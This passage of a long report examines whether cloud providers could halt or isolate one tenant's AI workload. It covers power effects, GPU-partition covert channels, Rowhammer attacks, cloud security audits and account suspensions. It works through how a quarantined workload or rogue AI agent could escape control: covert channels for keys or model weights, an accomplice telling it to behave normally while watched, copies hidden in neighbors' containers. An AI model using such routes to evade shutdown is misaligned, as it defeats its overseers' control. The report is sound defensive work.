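or more than half a megawatt, many times an hour. Power also drops when a job ends or crashes, according to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). To the electrical equipment, an emergency halt looks much like a crash.

A one-megawatt drop can still be significant inside the building. Each main switchboard in Meta's data center handles about three megawatts, so if all the target's nodes were on one switchboard, it would suddenly lose around a third of its load. The cooling and voltage controls would then have to adjust.

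One megawatt is small for the wider grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, addresses swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. It gives the example of a utility that allows rapid changes of up to 10 megawatts. A change that large would take about 1,260 of the H100 nodes that Latif and colleagues measured, more than the whole cluster in this example.

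NERC oversees the reliability of North America's grid. Its 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, mentions a proposal to register computing sites of 20 megawatts or more. The 1,024 nodes would use about 8.1 megawatts before cooling.

A halt would affect the grid if the tenant were much larger. A single tenant using 100,000 H100s, SB 1047's threshold at 16-bit precision, would account for

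12,500 × 7.92 = 99,000 kilowatts,

or 99 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, reports training campuses of 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts. The tenants whose training runs most concern a regulator are therefore also the ones whose sudden halt could disturb the power supply.

Grid operators have little time to respond to such a drop. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes large customers reducing their demand within seconds, which leaves "little or no room for real-time responses". In its alert, NERC asks but does not require grid planners to find out how quickly each computing site's demand can fall and to study sudden reductions that customers initiate. A regulator that might order a halt at one of the largest sites should tell the grid operator in advance how large the drop is likely to be.

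Switching off the nodes in groups wouldn't help much if they were all training one model, because losing the first group would stall the others and their power would fall too. NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips offer a better method. Choukse and colleagues describe how the provider can set how quickly a GPU's power may fall without using the tenant's software. The GPU burns extra power after its work stops, then winds down gradually. The provider could cut the networks immediately, let the training stall, and wait for the power to fall before switching off the servers.

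This makes the power check slower, because a GPU may keep using power after it has stopped doing useful work. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that would have a similar effect, spreading the drop in power over tens of seconds as seen from the grid. An inspector with a meter outside the rack could mistake a successful halt for a failed one.

### Trials of power-flexible data centers

Engineers have tested fast, selective control of AI jobs as a way to reduce electricity use when the grid is short of power. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in which researchers ran 212 jobs on 256 GPUs over 33 experiments. In 2026, they published results from a faster test in London.

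The London trial took place over five days in December 2025, as a new Nebius data center was coming into service. Conductor, a program made by Emerald AI, controlled a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Dozens of jobs ran at once, mostly adapting open models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to particular tasks, and a scheduler chose new ones at random. National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests to change the cluster's power use, some without warning.

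Conductor read each job's priority from the Slurm scheduler. When asked to cut power, it paused lower-priority jobs or limited the power of their GPUs. In a test based on a 2019 British power failure, it cut the cluster's power by about 30% within 40 seconds, according to Williams and colleagues. National Grid's announcement, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026), puts the time at roughly 30 seconds. Another surprise request, for a 40% cut, took about a minute. The trial set more than 200 power targets, and Conductor met all of them.

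*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance in a 10-hour test. That figure does not come from the 40-second cut. For the 40% cut, the paper reports that the highest-priority jobs maintained their performance but gives no percentage. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes the high-priority workloads as simulated, so no paying customer's work was at risk.

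In the trial, software picked out certain jobs in a busy cluster and slowed or paused them in under a minute, while other jobs ran at nearly full speed. A provider whose scheduler labels every job with its tenant could probably use the same method to pause one tenant's jobs.

But every job in the trial cooperated. Conductor relied on the priority labels in Slurm, and a hostile tenant that controlled its own labels would mark everything as critical. Large bare metal tenants usually run their own schedulers, which the provider can't control. The slowed jobs also kept computing, and the trial didn't test whether anyone could cut off their credentials, networks or storage.

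The measure of success was different too. Conductor had to reduce the cluster's total power by about

130 × 0.3 = 39 kilowatts,

and it could do so by slowing many jobs slightly. A quarantine has to bring one tenant's jobs to zero, including any that the tenant has hidden. The cut was also only about as large as the demand of five H100 training nodes, compared with 128 in the example.

NVIDIA and National Grid's investment arm both own stakes in Emerald AI, so the partners had an interest in a good result. There is still little reason to doubt the power measurements, which the researchers compared with separate readings from Nebius's rack meters. But an independent replication would be worthwhile, especially on a larger cluster.

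None of the trials, engineering papers or provider manuals cited so far describes a drill in which a provider halted one tenant on a shared AI cluster and measured the effect on the others. Providers may run such drills privately. The individual commands are well documented, but no comparable public evidence shows that a provider can find all of a resisting tenant's machines, cut them off and stop them in the right order before the tenant reacts.

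## Laboratory attacks on accelerator partitions

Researchers have found several ways for programs in different partitions of one GPU to signal to each other without a network connection. The fastest published channel between MIG partitions carries about 31,000 bits per second. At that speed, a quarantined workload could send a password to a cooperating program in a neighboring partition almost instantly, but would need years to send a large model.

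The attacks rely on components that MIG does not partition. Some use covert channels, and others use side channels, through which one tenant learns about another without its cooperation.

### PAGE404 and the GH200

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a 72-core Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but it reads its own memory faster. Hardware counters therefore track how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the data in use to the GPU.

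The researchers found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters and that all MIG partitions share them. A program that uses many counters can erase the counts of a program in another partition. The second program's data then stays where it is for longer, and the second program can detect this. A sender can transmit a one by causing this effect and a zero by doing nothing.

Neither program needs administrator rights. In the tests, each tenant had its own container and MIG partition, but the containers shared a driver. The paper treats this setup as the strongest separation available on a GH200, because NVIDIA's vGPU software, which gives each tenant a separate driver, doesn't support the GH200's Arm processor.

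The counters carried 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second but increased the error rate to about 5%. A second channel used the shared driver, which takes longer to move one tenant's data when another tenant keeps it busy. It reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate but worked in only about half of the runs.

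The same effects also reveal what a neighbor is doing. The researchers used the counters to identify, with 94% accuracy, which of ten programs was running in another partition. They had altered those programs to use the processor's memory, because the counters would have shown little otherwise. The driver's delays were more revealing because they required no such changes. The researchers used them to identify which of 20 language models a neighbor was running with about 94% accuracy, and to distinguish 25 ordinary processor programs with 89% accuracy, even though those programs didn't use the GPU.

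Accuracy fell when Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their classifier on one GH200 and tested it on another, rented from Lambda. It still identified the language model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The researchers also estimated how much text a neighbor's model had handled. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model answering one request at a time, their estimates of the combined length of the prompt and answer were off by an average of 4.6 tokens (words or pieces of words). The totals for the 20 prompts ranged from 23 to 146 tokens. The attack did not recover any of the words.

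NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack works without a shared NVLink connection, and that on systems with several GH200s, tenants could still affect one another through the driver.

NVIDIA's point about coarse information is reasonable for side channels, since knowing that a neighbor runs Gemma is rarely useful. It doesn't apply to covert channels, because the quarantined workload would be a deliberate sender and could transmit exact data.

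### Other leaks between partitions

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes what the researchers believe was the first attack on MIG. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones. It keeps recent translations in small stores called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), and the researchers found that MIG did not divide the last and largest of these between partitions. A sender could push out a receiver's translations, raising the receiver's time for one memory access from under 850 clock cycles to more than 1,250.

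In the laboratory, this channel carried about 31,000 bits per second on an A30 GPU, with a 0.2% error rate. The researchers then tried it on Puzl, a commercial cloud that rented out MIG partitions. They opened accounts until three of their own tenants were on the same A100, and measured almost the same speed. When the sender's partition was also training an image-recognition model, the speed fell to about 25,000 bits per second. Training in the third partition made almost no difference, so a provider can't rely on other tenants' workloads to disrupt the channel.

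Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened an investigation but had not updated them by the time they published. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Behind Bars* that NVIDIA has since said its Hopper GPUs, the generation after the A100, fix the problem. They found a different leak on Hopper.

Gu and colleagues built a channel between MIG partitions of an H100 using memory barriers, which are instructions that make a GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. They confirmed that ordinary reads and writes in one partition did not displace data from another partition's section of the cache, but barriers in one partition slowed certain reads in the others by about 0.7%. Two unprivileged programs could use this slowdown to communicate at up to 1,570 bits per second. The maximum fell to between 770 and 930 bits per second when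 two other workloads created noise on the same GPU.

On an H100, a program triggers barriers whenever it starts a new calculation on the GPU, so their timing reveals what kind of work it is doing. Gu and colleagues used this timing to identify, with 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models a neighbor was using. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, they also determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. This works well only if the model handles one request at a time, because otherwise answers overlap.

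An H200 gave consistent results. On the older A100 and A30, the covert channel worked but the side-channel attacks did not, because starting a calculation on those GPUs does not trigger barriers. Changing the driver version made no difference. The researchers could not test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver.

NVIDIA asked for a three-month delay before publication and gave no details of any fix for Hopper. It told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly, which weakens the signal. The researchers had no access to AMD's MI300X, which can be divided in a similar way. After an internal investigation, AMD said it would advise customers to keep following established practices against side channels.

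Fixing one leak has not secured the partitions. NVIDIA says Hopper closed the TLB channel, but the barrier channel and the GH200's counters are both on Hopper hardware. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) describes more channels between MIG partitions, which use changes in the memory's clock frequency and the GPU's video units. Giving each tenant a separate vGPU may not be enough either, because Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *MIGraine*, that found leaks between partitions even with that protection. A regulator should assume that other channels remain undiscovered.

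Two tenants with separate GPUs in the same server may also be able to communicate. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a covert channel over NVLink that carried 70,590 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate. The tests used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are older than the A100, so the result may not apply to the NVLink partitions on current servers.

### How much a covert channel can carry

A 256-bit encryption key would pass through the GH200's counters in

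256 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 0.03 seconds.

At an error rate of 1.5%, about four of the bits would be wrong, but the sender could transmit the key five times in 0.15 seconds and let the receiver compare the copies. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 8,500 ≈ 9.4 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 30 years. The table repeats both calculations for the other channels.

| Shared component | GPU | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
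|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-access counters | GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |
| Driver | GH200 | 8,100 | 0.03 seconds | 31 years |
| Last-level TLB | A30, A100 | 31,000 | 0.008 seconds | 8 years |
| Effects of memory barriers | H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 160 years |
| NVLink between whole GPUs | P100, V100 | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 4 years |

A tenant that rents only part of a GPU probably has a small model, so the risk is greater than the terabyte figure suggests. A model with a billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up half a gigabyte and could be leaked through the GH200's counters in about five and a half days. Developers also customize existing models with small files called adapters, and leaking a 50-megabyte adapter would take about 13 hours. Either could be leaked in full if investigators kept the workload isolated but running for a week.

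Signals can also travel into the quarantined partition. An accomplice could send a 100-character instruction in about a tenth of a second, for example telling the isolated program to erase its files or to behave normally while investigators watch.

### Corrupting another program's memory

Other researchers have used Rowhammer to change data in GPU memory that their programs had no permission to access. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which reading some rows of cells very rapidly can flip bits in adjacent rows. Similar attacks on CPU memory are more than a decade old.

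In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6. They assumed that the attacker was an ordinary user who took turns with the victim on the same GPU, and that the memory's error-correcting code (ECC) was turned off. They flipped only eight bits in the parts of the memory they tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

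One flipped bit was enough to ruin a model. In each of five image-recognition models, the researchers changed the most significant bit of a number's exponent. For a 16-bit number, this can multiply the value by

2¹⁶ = 65,536.

The models' accuracy fell by 56% to 80%. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC corrects any single wrong bit in a block of data and detects two wrong bits.

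*GPUBreach* (2026) used similar bit flips to alter the tables that determine which memory each program can reach. An ordinary user could then read and change other programs' data on the GPU, and then take control of the whole server. This attack also assumed that ECC was off.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, defeated ECC. With ECC off, they raised the number of flipped bits on the A6000 from GPUHammer's 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000. With ECC on, they still caused 94 errors that the code detected but could not correct, and one that it wrongly treated as corrected. An ordinary user could exploit that last error to gain full administrator rights on the server. The detected errors could also give the user those rights, but only if the server had its IOMMU, which limits the memory that devices can reach, turned off. The GPU left time for this because it took about 10 milliseconds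 to shut down after each detected error.

The attack on ECC assumed a machine with one tenant, so it shows a user becoming an administrator rather than one tenant attacking another. But a tenant who gained administrator rights on a shared server could interfere with the provider's software for stopping jobs. The provider might then have to cut the server's power, which would also stop the other tenants' jobs.

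An attacker could also crash the neighbors directly. On the A6000, one uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused an error after about 1.02 hours of attack on average, and cite a typical repair time of 0.3 hours for cloud GPUs. If the attacker kept going, the GPU would be unavailable for

0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time. A target that learned of a quarantine could try this in revenge, but a provider that halts it within minutes would usually be faster.

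The accelerators in large AI clusters appear to be much less exposed. GPUThor worked on four GDDR6 workstation GPUs from the A6000's generation, but caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 GPUs that the researchers tested or on any with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the H100. NVIDIA's data center GPUs since the A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encounters it. The greater risk is at clouds that rent out cheaper cards. The researchers rented three of their four GPU models from a provider that gave them no option to turn on ECC.

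The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026. NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, and the attack code was scheduled for release on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for scientists, told its security contacts that the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. A provider that tracks only flaws with CVE numbers could miss it.

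### Data left in GPU memory

Some GPUs have exposed a tenant's data after the tenant's program finished. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each computing unit in a GPU has a small, fast working memory. The affected GPUs did not clear it between programs, so an ordinary program could read what the previous one had left there.

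On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes of data while a seven-billion-parameter language model answered one question, which was enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. They found no such leak on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested.

Apple fixed the problem in its newest chips, and Qualcomm issued a patch for some devices. AMD announced an optional mode that clears the working memory between programs and prevents them from running at the same time. A provider using affected AMD hardware would need to turn this mode on and would lose some of the benefit of sharing.

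In a quarantine, leftover data is a reason to clear a GPU before giving it to anyone else. It is a smaller problem than a covert channel because a halted program can't add to the data it left.

### How closely the experiments match a real cluster

The researchers arranged for the sender and receiver to share a GPU. A real target would have to get an accomplice onto the same chip before the quarantine, without controlling where the provider places its customers. Zhang and colleagues did this on a commercial cloud by opening several accounts, but it might take far longer on a cloud with thousands of GPUs. A provider could make it harder by moving tenants around or by keeping new customers off GPUs that riskier ones use.

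The sender and receiver also had to agree in advance on how to communicate. This is realistic for a planned escape but less so for a model that starts misbehaving unexpectedly. Such a model would need to find the channel on its own and have a program listening in the neighboring partition.

In the side-channel experiments, each classifier chose from a short list of programs it had been trained on, so 94% accuracy on 20 models doesn't mean that a spy could recognize whatever model another tenant was running. A provider also couldn't rely on these attacks to find a stolen model, particularly if someone had modified it.

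The MIG studies give covert-channel speeds for only the A30, A100, H100 and GH200 GPUs. NVIDIA states that Blackwell isolates partitions better, which is plausible, but Gu and colleagues give no measurements that confirm it. They also could not test AMD's partitions.

None of the MIG attacks applies to a tenant that has whole nodes to itself, as most large training runs do, because no other tenant can run programs on its GPUs.

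### Halting or isolating a target on a shared GPU

A covert channel needs a running sender, so a complete halt closes it. The GH200's counters are a minor exception. Their counts survive when a program ends, as long as another program keeps the GPU active. Each counter moves data after 256 reads and so can hold at most eight bits of information, which means that all 256 together could preserve no more than

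256 × 8 = 2,048 bits.

That would hold eight encryption keys, but nobody has shown that an accomplice could read such a message. The driver also clears every counter when a program starts on an idle GPU.

Halting the target has one small effect on the other partitions. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found that when a program in one MIG partition ends, the GPU empties the cache sections of all the partitions. The H100 in their tests has 50 megabytes of this cache and can read its main memory at roughly two terabytes per second, so refilling the cache takes about

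(50 × 10⁶) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 0.000025 seconds.

No neighbor would notice a delay that short.

Isolating a target that is still running is much harder. Blocking its network and storage doesn't affect these channels. On a GH200, the provider can configure NVIDIA's driver not to move data in response to the counters, which should stop both channels in PAGE404. Gu and colleagues propose no comparable setting for memory barriers. The surest remedy is to remove every other tenant from the GPU, but that interrupts the tenants the quarantine was supposed to protect.

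Jamming the channel is less disruptive. Zhang and colleagues built a program that ran in a spare MIG partition, monitored the shared TLB for suspicious use, and flooded it with noise. The noise blocked the messages, and a neighbor's training job still finished in about 79 minutes, as it had without the program. But the method requires a free partition and blocks only that one channel.

If the targeted tenant uses both whole nodes and MIG partitions, the provider could isolate the nodes for investigators and halt the programs in the partitions. An order to isolate a tenant should explicitly allow this, so the provider doesn't have to choose between following the order's wording and stopping the leak.

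## Security audits of commercial AI clouds

Testers have found faults in commercial AI clouds that are much easier to exploit than leaks between GPU partitions. Most come from wrong settings or outdated software. The largest public set of findings comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for the firm's ClusterMAX rating system between April and July 2026 and published the security results in August.

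### How the testers worked

Providers supplied the clusters, and the testers logged in as an ordinary customer would. They compared the installed software with versions known to be vulnerable, checked the settings and looked for traces of other tenants. They also interviewed providers and customers about things a tenant can't see, such as how a provider reinstalls machines. In some cases they built an attack to prove a weakness was real, writing the code by hand or with help from open-weight AI models. They used only publicly documented weaknesses, some more than three years old, so anyone who rented a node could have done the same.

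The testers told each provider how to reproduce and repair what they had found, and set a 90-day deadline. If a provider was slow, silent or confrontational, the testers informed its customers, prospective customers and investors. No deadline expired. The testers either checked each repair themselves or received written confirmation of it. Written confirmation is weaker evidence, since a provider that got a setting wrong once could also be wrong about having corrected it.

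SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in alarming findings. It sells subscriptions, consulting and data on GPU rental prices, and the August article advertised a fuller set of ratings that came out in September, partly behind a paywall. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* calls the analysis independent. The firm's standards also help at least one vendor. vCluster (2026), which makes software that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane, advertises that the 142 ClusterMAX criteria mention its product by name.

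The findings still look credible. One provider's marketing team twice asked the testers to remove or reword a sentence about a fault because it could damage the brand. The team didn't deny the fault and said engineers had fixed it by the end of 2025. The testers kept the sentence and corrected the month of the test.

### Faults in the networks

Partition keys separate tenants on an InfiniBand backend. NVIDIA describes them as a strong guarantee of isolation because tenants can't choose their own partitions. The guarantee depends on the provider assigning partitions correctly, and Nanos and colleagues found two clusters where the provider had not done so.

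In one audit, the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. A standard diagnostic tool returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and some of the names identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key, which protects the subnet manager's database.

The other cluster was insecure and broken. The testers' four nodes correctly belonged to a private partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The testers couldn't get a test signal from one of their own nodes to another, yet they could list 80 nodes. The provider had also set no management key. The provider said that the cluster hadn't finished commissioning and that staff had skipped the key in their hurry to hand over the machines. Even if that is true, a provider short of time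 could do the same with a paying customer's cluster.

The mistake is easy to make because full membership of the default partition is the standard setting, which NVIDIA tells operators to change to limited membership. In April 2026, Nanos and colleagues named two providers that had made similar mistakes, FPT Smart Cloud of Vietnam and Ori, which has since become part of Radiant. In tests in late 2025, testers could see every other customer's endpoints at both providers. The August article doesn't name the two providers whose keys were set wrongly, so the two articles could describe two to four affected companies in total.

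The testers listed another tenant's node but don't report trying to send data to it. Full members of the same partition can normally exchange data, though, so a regulator should assume that these tenants could have done so.

On the frontend, some providers had not given each tenant its own virtual network, and others had left the management network open, so the testers could see information about other tenants' servers. The testers found the open RShim link to a DPU after checking only a handful of providers. They don't report using it to take over the DPU.

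### One key for every tenant's data

One provider's monitoring dashboard showed the testers their own four nodes and one machine belonging to another tenant. After reporting this, they found that the dashboard's key could read every tenant's measurements. The tenants included banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The provider repaired the fault within a week, and the testers confirmed the repair.

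The key exposed GPU activity, the names of projects and containers, storage use, counts of requests to language models, and readings from firewalls and switches. It apparently did not expose model weights or the text of requests. The firewall and switch readings may matter most for a quarantine, because a target watching them could notice that its provider had started cutting connections.

The same data also identified the customers of resellers that used the platform. This was a serious privacy breach, but it suggests that some providers already collect enough information to tell a reseller's customers apart. Such a provider might be able to stop one customer's workload without waiting for the reseller.

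### Running code in another tenant's space

The most serious finding was a series of faults at one provider that let the testers run their own code in another tenant's space. The provider used vCluster's free software to give each tenant a separate control plane, but the tenants' containers ran on the same nodes. Using their own account, the testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines.

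The testers then found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date, the rules meant to block traffic between tenants were not working properly, and the program controlling the containers on each node was reachable from the internet. Together these faults offered three possible routes into another tenant's space. The testers built an attack using one of these routes in an afternoon and tried it on a second account that the provider had set up for them, so no customer was harmed.

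One of the cluster's real tenants was a company that served open models to the public. An attacker could have read its users' requests and possibly changed the answers. Many people let coding agents run commands that a model returns, so a changed answer might also have let the attacker run programs on those people's computers.

A target with this kind of access could survive a quarantine that looked complete by starting a copy of its program in a neighbor's containers before the provider acted. The provider would then halt everything on the target's account and find nothing left, while the copy kept running under the neighbor's name and using the neighbor's internet connection. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces a post that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote after the audit appeared, warning that rogue AI agents would try to take over a neocloud to run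 more copies of themselves.

vCluster accepts the findings in its reply, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), and attributes them to the provider's configuration. In its documentation, vCluster tells companies that rent to outside customers to give each tenant private nodes, because shared nodes separate only the tenants' control planes, which does not stop a program that breaks out of its container on a machine two tenants share. It adds that private nodes are not enough unless each tenant's nodes also have their own virtual network.

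vCluster sells software for setting up private nodes, so the advice is good for its business. It is also what NVIDIA recommends for tenants who don't trust each other. And vCluster is open about an awkward precedent: CoreWeave once used the shared arrangement for its own customers, then spent years building a replacement.

SemiAnalysis put vCluster in touch with the provider before publication, and vCluster says it helped the provider move to a safer design. According to Nanos and colleagues, the fix was mainly to upgrade the software and follow its instructions, but it took repeated reminders over a few months.

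### NVIDIAScape and the protection of a VM

A container needs software on the host to give it access to a GPU, and on NVIDIA hardware this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with full administrator rights while a container is starting. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz discovered that this part accepted settings from the container without checking them, so a malicious customer could use it to take control of the host. They named the flaw NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266).

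Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security notice on July 15, with a corrected version of the toolkit available. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes a July 18 assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw but rated its technical impact "total".

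In 2026, Nanos and colleagues found that NVIDIAScape still worked at multiple providers. Their test program broke out of its container and gained administrator rights on the underlying operating system. But that operating system ran inside a VM, and the hypervisor still controlled which memory and devices the VM could use, so the program had taken over only the VM. To reach tenants in other VMs, it would have needed a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware. The testers didn't look for one, so the result shows only that the VM contained this attack.

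The provider could also have halted the tenant by destroying the VM. These protections disappear if the provider puts several tenants' containers in one VM, since a program that escaped its container would then control every container in that VM.

Without a VM, the program would control the physical server, and the provider might have to cut power to every tenant on that server to stop the program. Wiz advises never relying on containers alone to separate customers.

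A provider that promptly installed the corrected toolkit would not have had this problem, but few of the audited neoclouds automatically tracked new security notices. Most updated their software on a fixed schedule, once a month or less often. Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

### Hyperscalers and other testers

The best comparison between a hyperscaler and smaller providers is a conference talk from Wiz, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), which described using one flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit against more than ten cloud services. On Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, escaping the container gave the researchers no access to other tenants. At Replicate, which runs models for its customers, they reached a limited amount of data and the company detected them. At Paperspace, a GPU cloud owned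 by DigitalOcean, they could reach every tenant's models, passwords and source code.

The result at Azure is encouraging because the attackers were skilled and independent of Microsoft. But it covers only one service and one kind of attack, and the researchers were trying to reach other tenants, not to resist being shut down. In the SemiAnalysis audit, Azure's Kubernetes environment had up-to-date container software, but both it and a Slurm environment had NVIDIA drivers older than the recommended minimum. An old driver could contain a known flaw, but the testers don't report breaking Azure's isolation.

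Amazon has moved toward the design that contained NVIDIAScape. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports a new service that places containers behind their own VM boundary. The design is sensible, but a product announcement is much weaker evidence than an attack by outsiders.

Large companies can also make basic mistakes. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that researchers at the company Accomplish had found a flaw in Cloudflare's container service that could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads. Cloudflare says it has fixed the flaw. The service is not an AI cluster, but the same flaw in one could expose a halted tenant's files to the next customer.

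Other public tests of neoclouds are scarce. Gladney (2026), in *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds*, offers security teams a method for assessing these companies but no test results. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and said he found only one he would trust with customers' workloads, according to Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*. Wendell wrote that some of the others lacked a "basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". The one he trusted was apparently Nebius, which Databricks uses. His opinion is consistent with the audit, but he published no measurements that anyone could check.

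### Why the audits give no failure rate

Nanos and colleagues count 323 GPU cloud providers worldwide, so the security audit covers about 8% of them with its 25. The sample isn't random, because each provider had to agree to supply a cluster. Providers could also prepare their clusters carefully, and both factors would make the results look better than normal. The cluster with 80 visible nodes was unfinished, which could make the results look worse. The audit doesn't report how many of the 25 providers had each fault.

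Even a random sample of this size would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 11% of all providers had a particular fault. The chance that 25 providers chosen at random would all be free of it is

0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in 20. A regulator that tested 25 and found nothing could therefore not exclude the possibility that around a tenth of the market had the fault.

The ClusterMAX ratings can't substitute for a failure rate because they combine security with nine other categories, including price and availability, and rank providers against one another. Only 19 providers earned a medal in September 2026, but knowing whether a provider has a gold medal would not let a regulator conclude whether it separates its tenants properly.

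Keeping most providers anonymous probably encourages them to cooperate, but it means a regulator can't send an inspector back to see whether the faults have returned, and customers can't find out whether they were exposed.

The audits show that some companies were renting out clusters with faults that ordinary customers could exploit. Even one confirmed example shows that a regulator can't rely on a provider's word that its tenants are separate.

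None of the testers tried to quarantine a tenant, but one of SemiAnalysis's reliability tests may be relevant to how well a provider could do it. When Nanos and colleagues simulated a simple hardware failure at Ori, its systems raised no automatic alert and replaced no node for 18 hours. A provider that misses a failed node might also miss that a node it meant to stop is still running.

### Faults that would defeat a quarantine

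The table applies the findings to a hostile tenant that knows about the fault. The effects are inferences from how the systems work, since no one has tested them during a quarantine.

| Fault | Effect on a halt | Effect on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Default partition left active | None | The target can still reach neighbors after losing its private partition |
| No management key | None | The target might restore access that the provider has removed |
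| Tenant can reach the DPU | None if the provider cuts the power | The target might disable the rules that block its traffic |
| Management network open to tenants | The target might switch nodes back on if it can log in to their BMCs | The network is another path between nodes |
| Monitoring key that reads all tenants' data | None, although the target may get a warning | An accomplice could read signals hidden in the target's measurements |
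| Container escape inside the target's own VM | None, because the provider can destroy the VM | None if the network rules are outside the VM |
| Container escape on a shared server | The provider may have to stop every tenant on the server | The target can reach its neighbors' data and connections |
| Ability to run code in a neighbor's space | A copy may survive under the neighbor's account | A copy may already be outside the isolated area |

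As long as the provider can still cut the power, most of the faults do no more than expose data. The last two are the most likely to make a halt fail, and both arise where tenants share machines. If a provider suspects that a target has entered a neighbor's containers, it has to search them for programs that don't belong there or stop the neighbor too.

A provider has to make these repairs before an order arrives. It might correct a partition setting in minutes, but the provider that shared nodes between tenants needed months to change its design.

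## Real cases of cutting off one customer

Cloud companies have cut off individual customers over how they used the service and, at least once, by accident. Those customers were running ordinary software or using hosted services, so their cases are better evidence about decisions, records and mistakes than about stopping a large AI job. An intrusion in July 2026 is closer to that situation because OpenAI had to stop its own AI agents after they broke into another company's systems.

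### Parler and an Israeli military unit

Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. No government ordered it to. Amazon wrote to Parler on January 9, saying that the network had failed to remove posts encouraging violence and that AWS would suspend its account just before midnight Pacific time on January 10. Parler went offline at about that time and sued the next day. On January 21 a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, declined to make Amazon restore the service. Parler returned with a different host on February 15.

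Amazon suspended Parler's AWS account, so it didn't have to work out what any particular machine was doing. Parler's users lost the site, but other AWS customers were apparently unaffected. Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it. It gave Parler a day's notice, which was reasonable for a customer accused of poor moderation but would be too long for someone running a stolen model, who could copy it elsewhere in under a minute.

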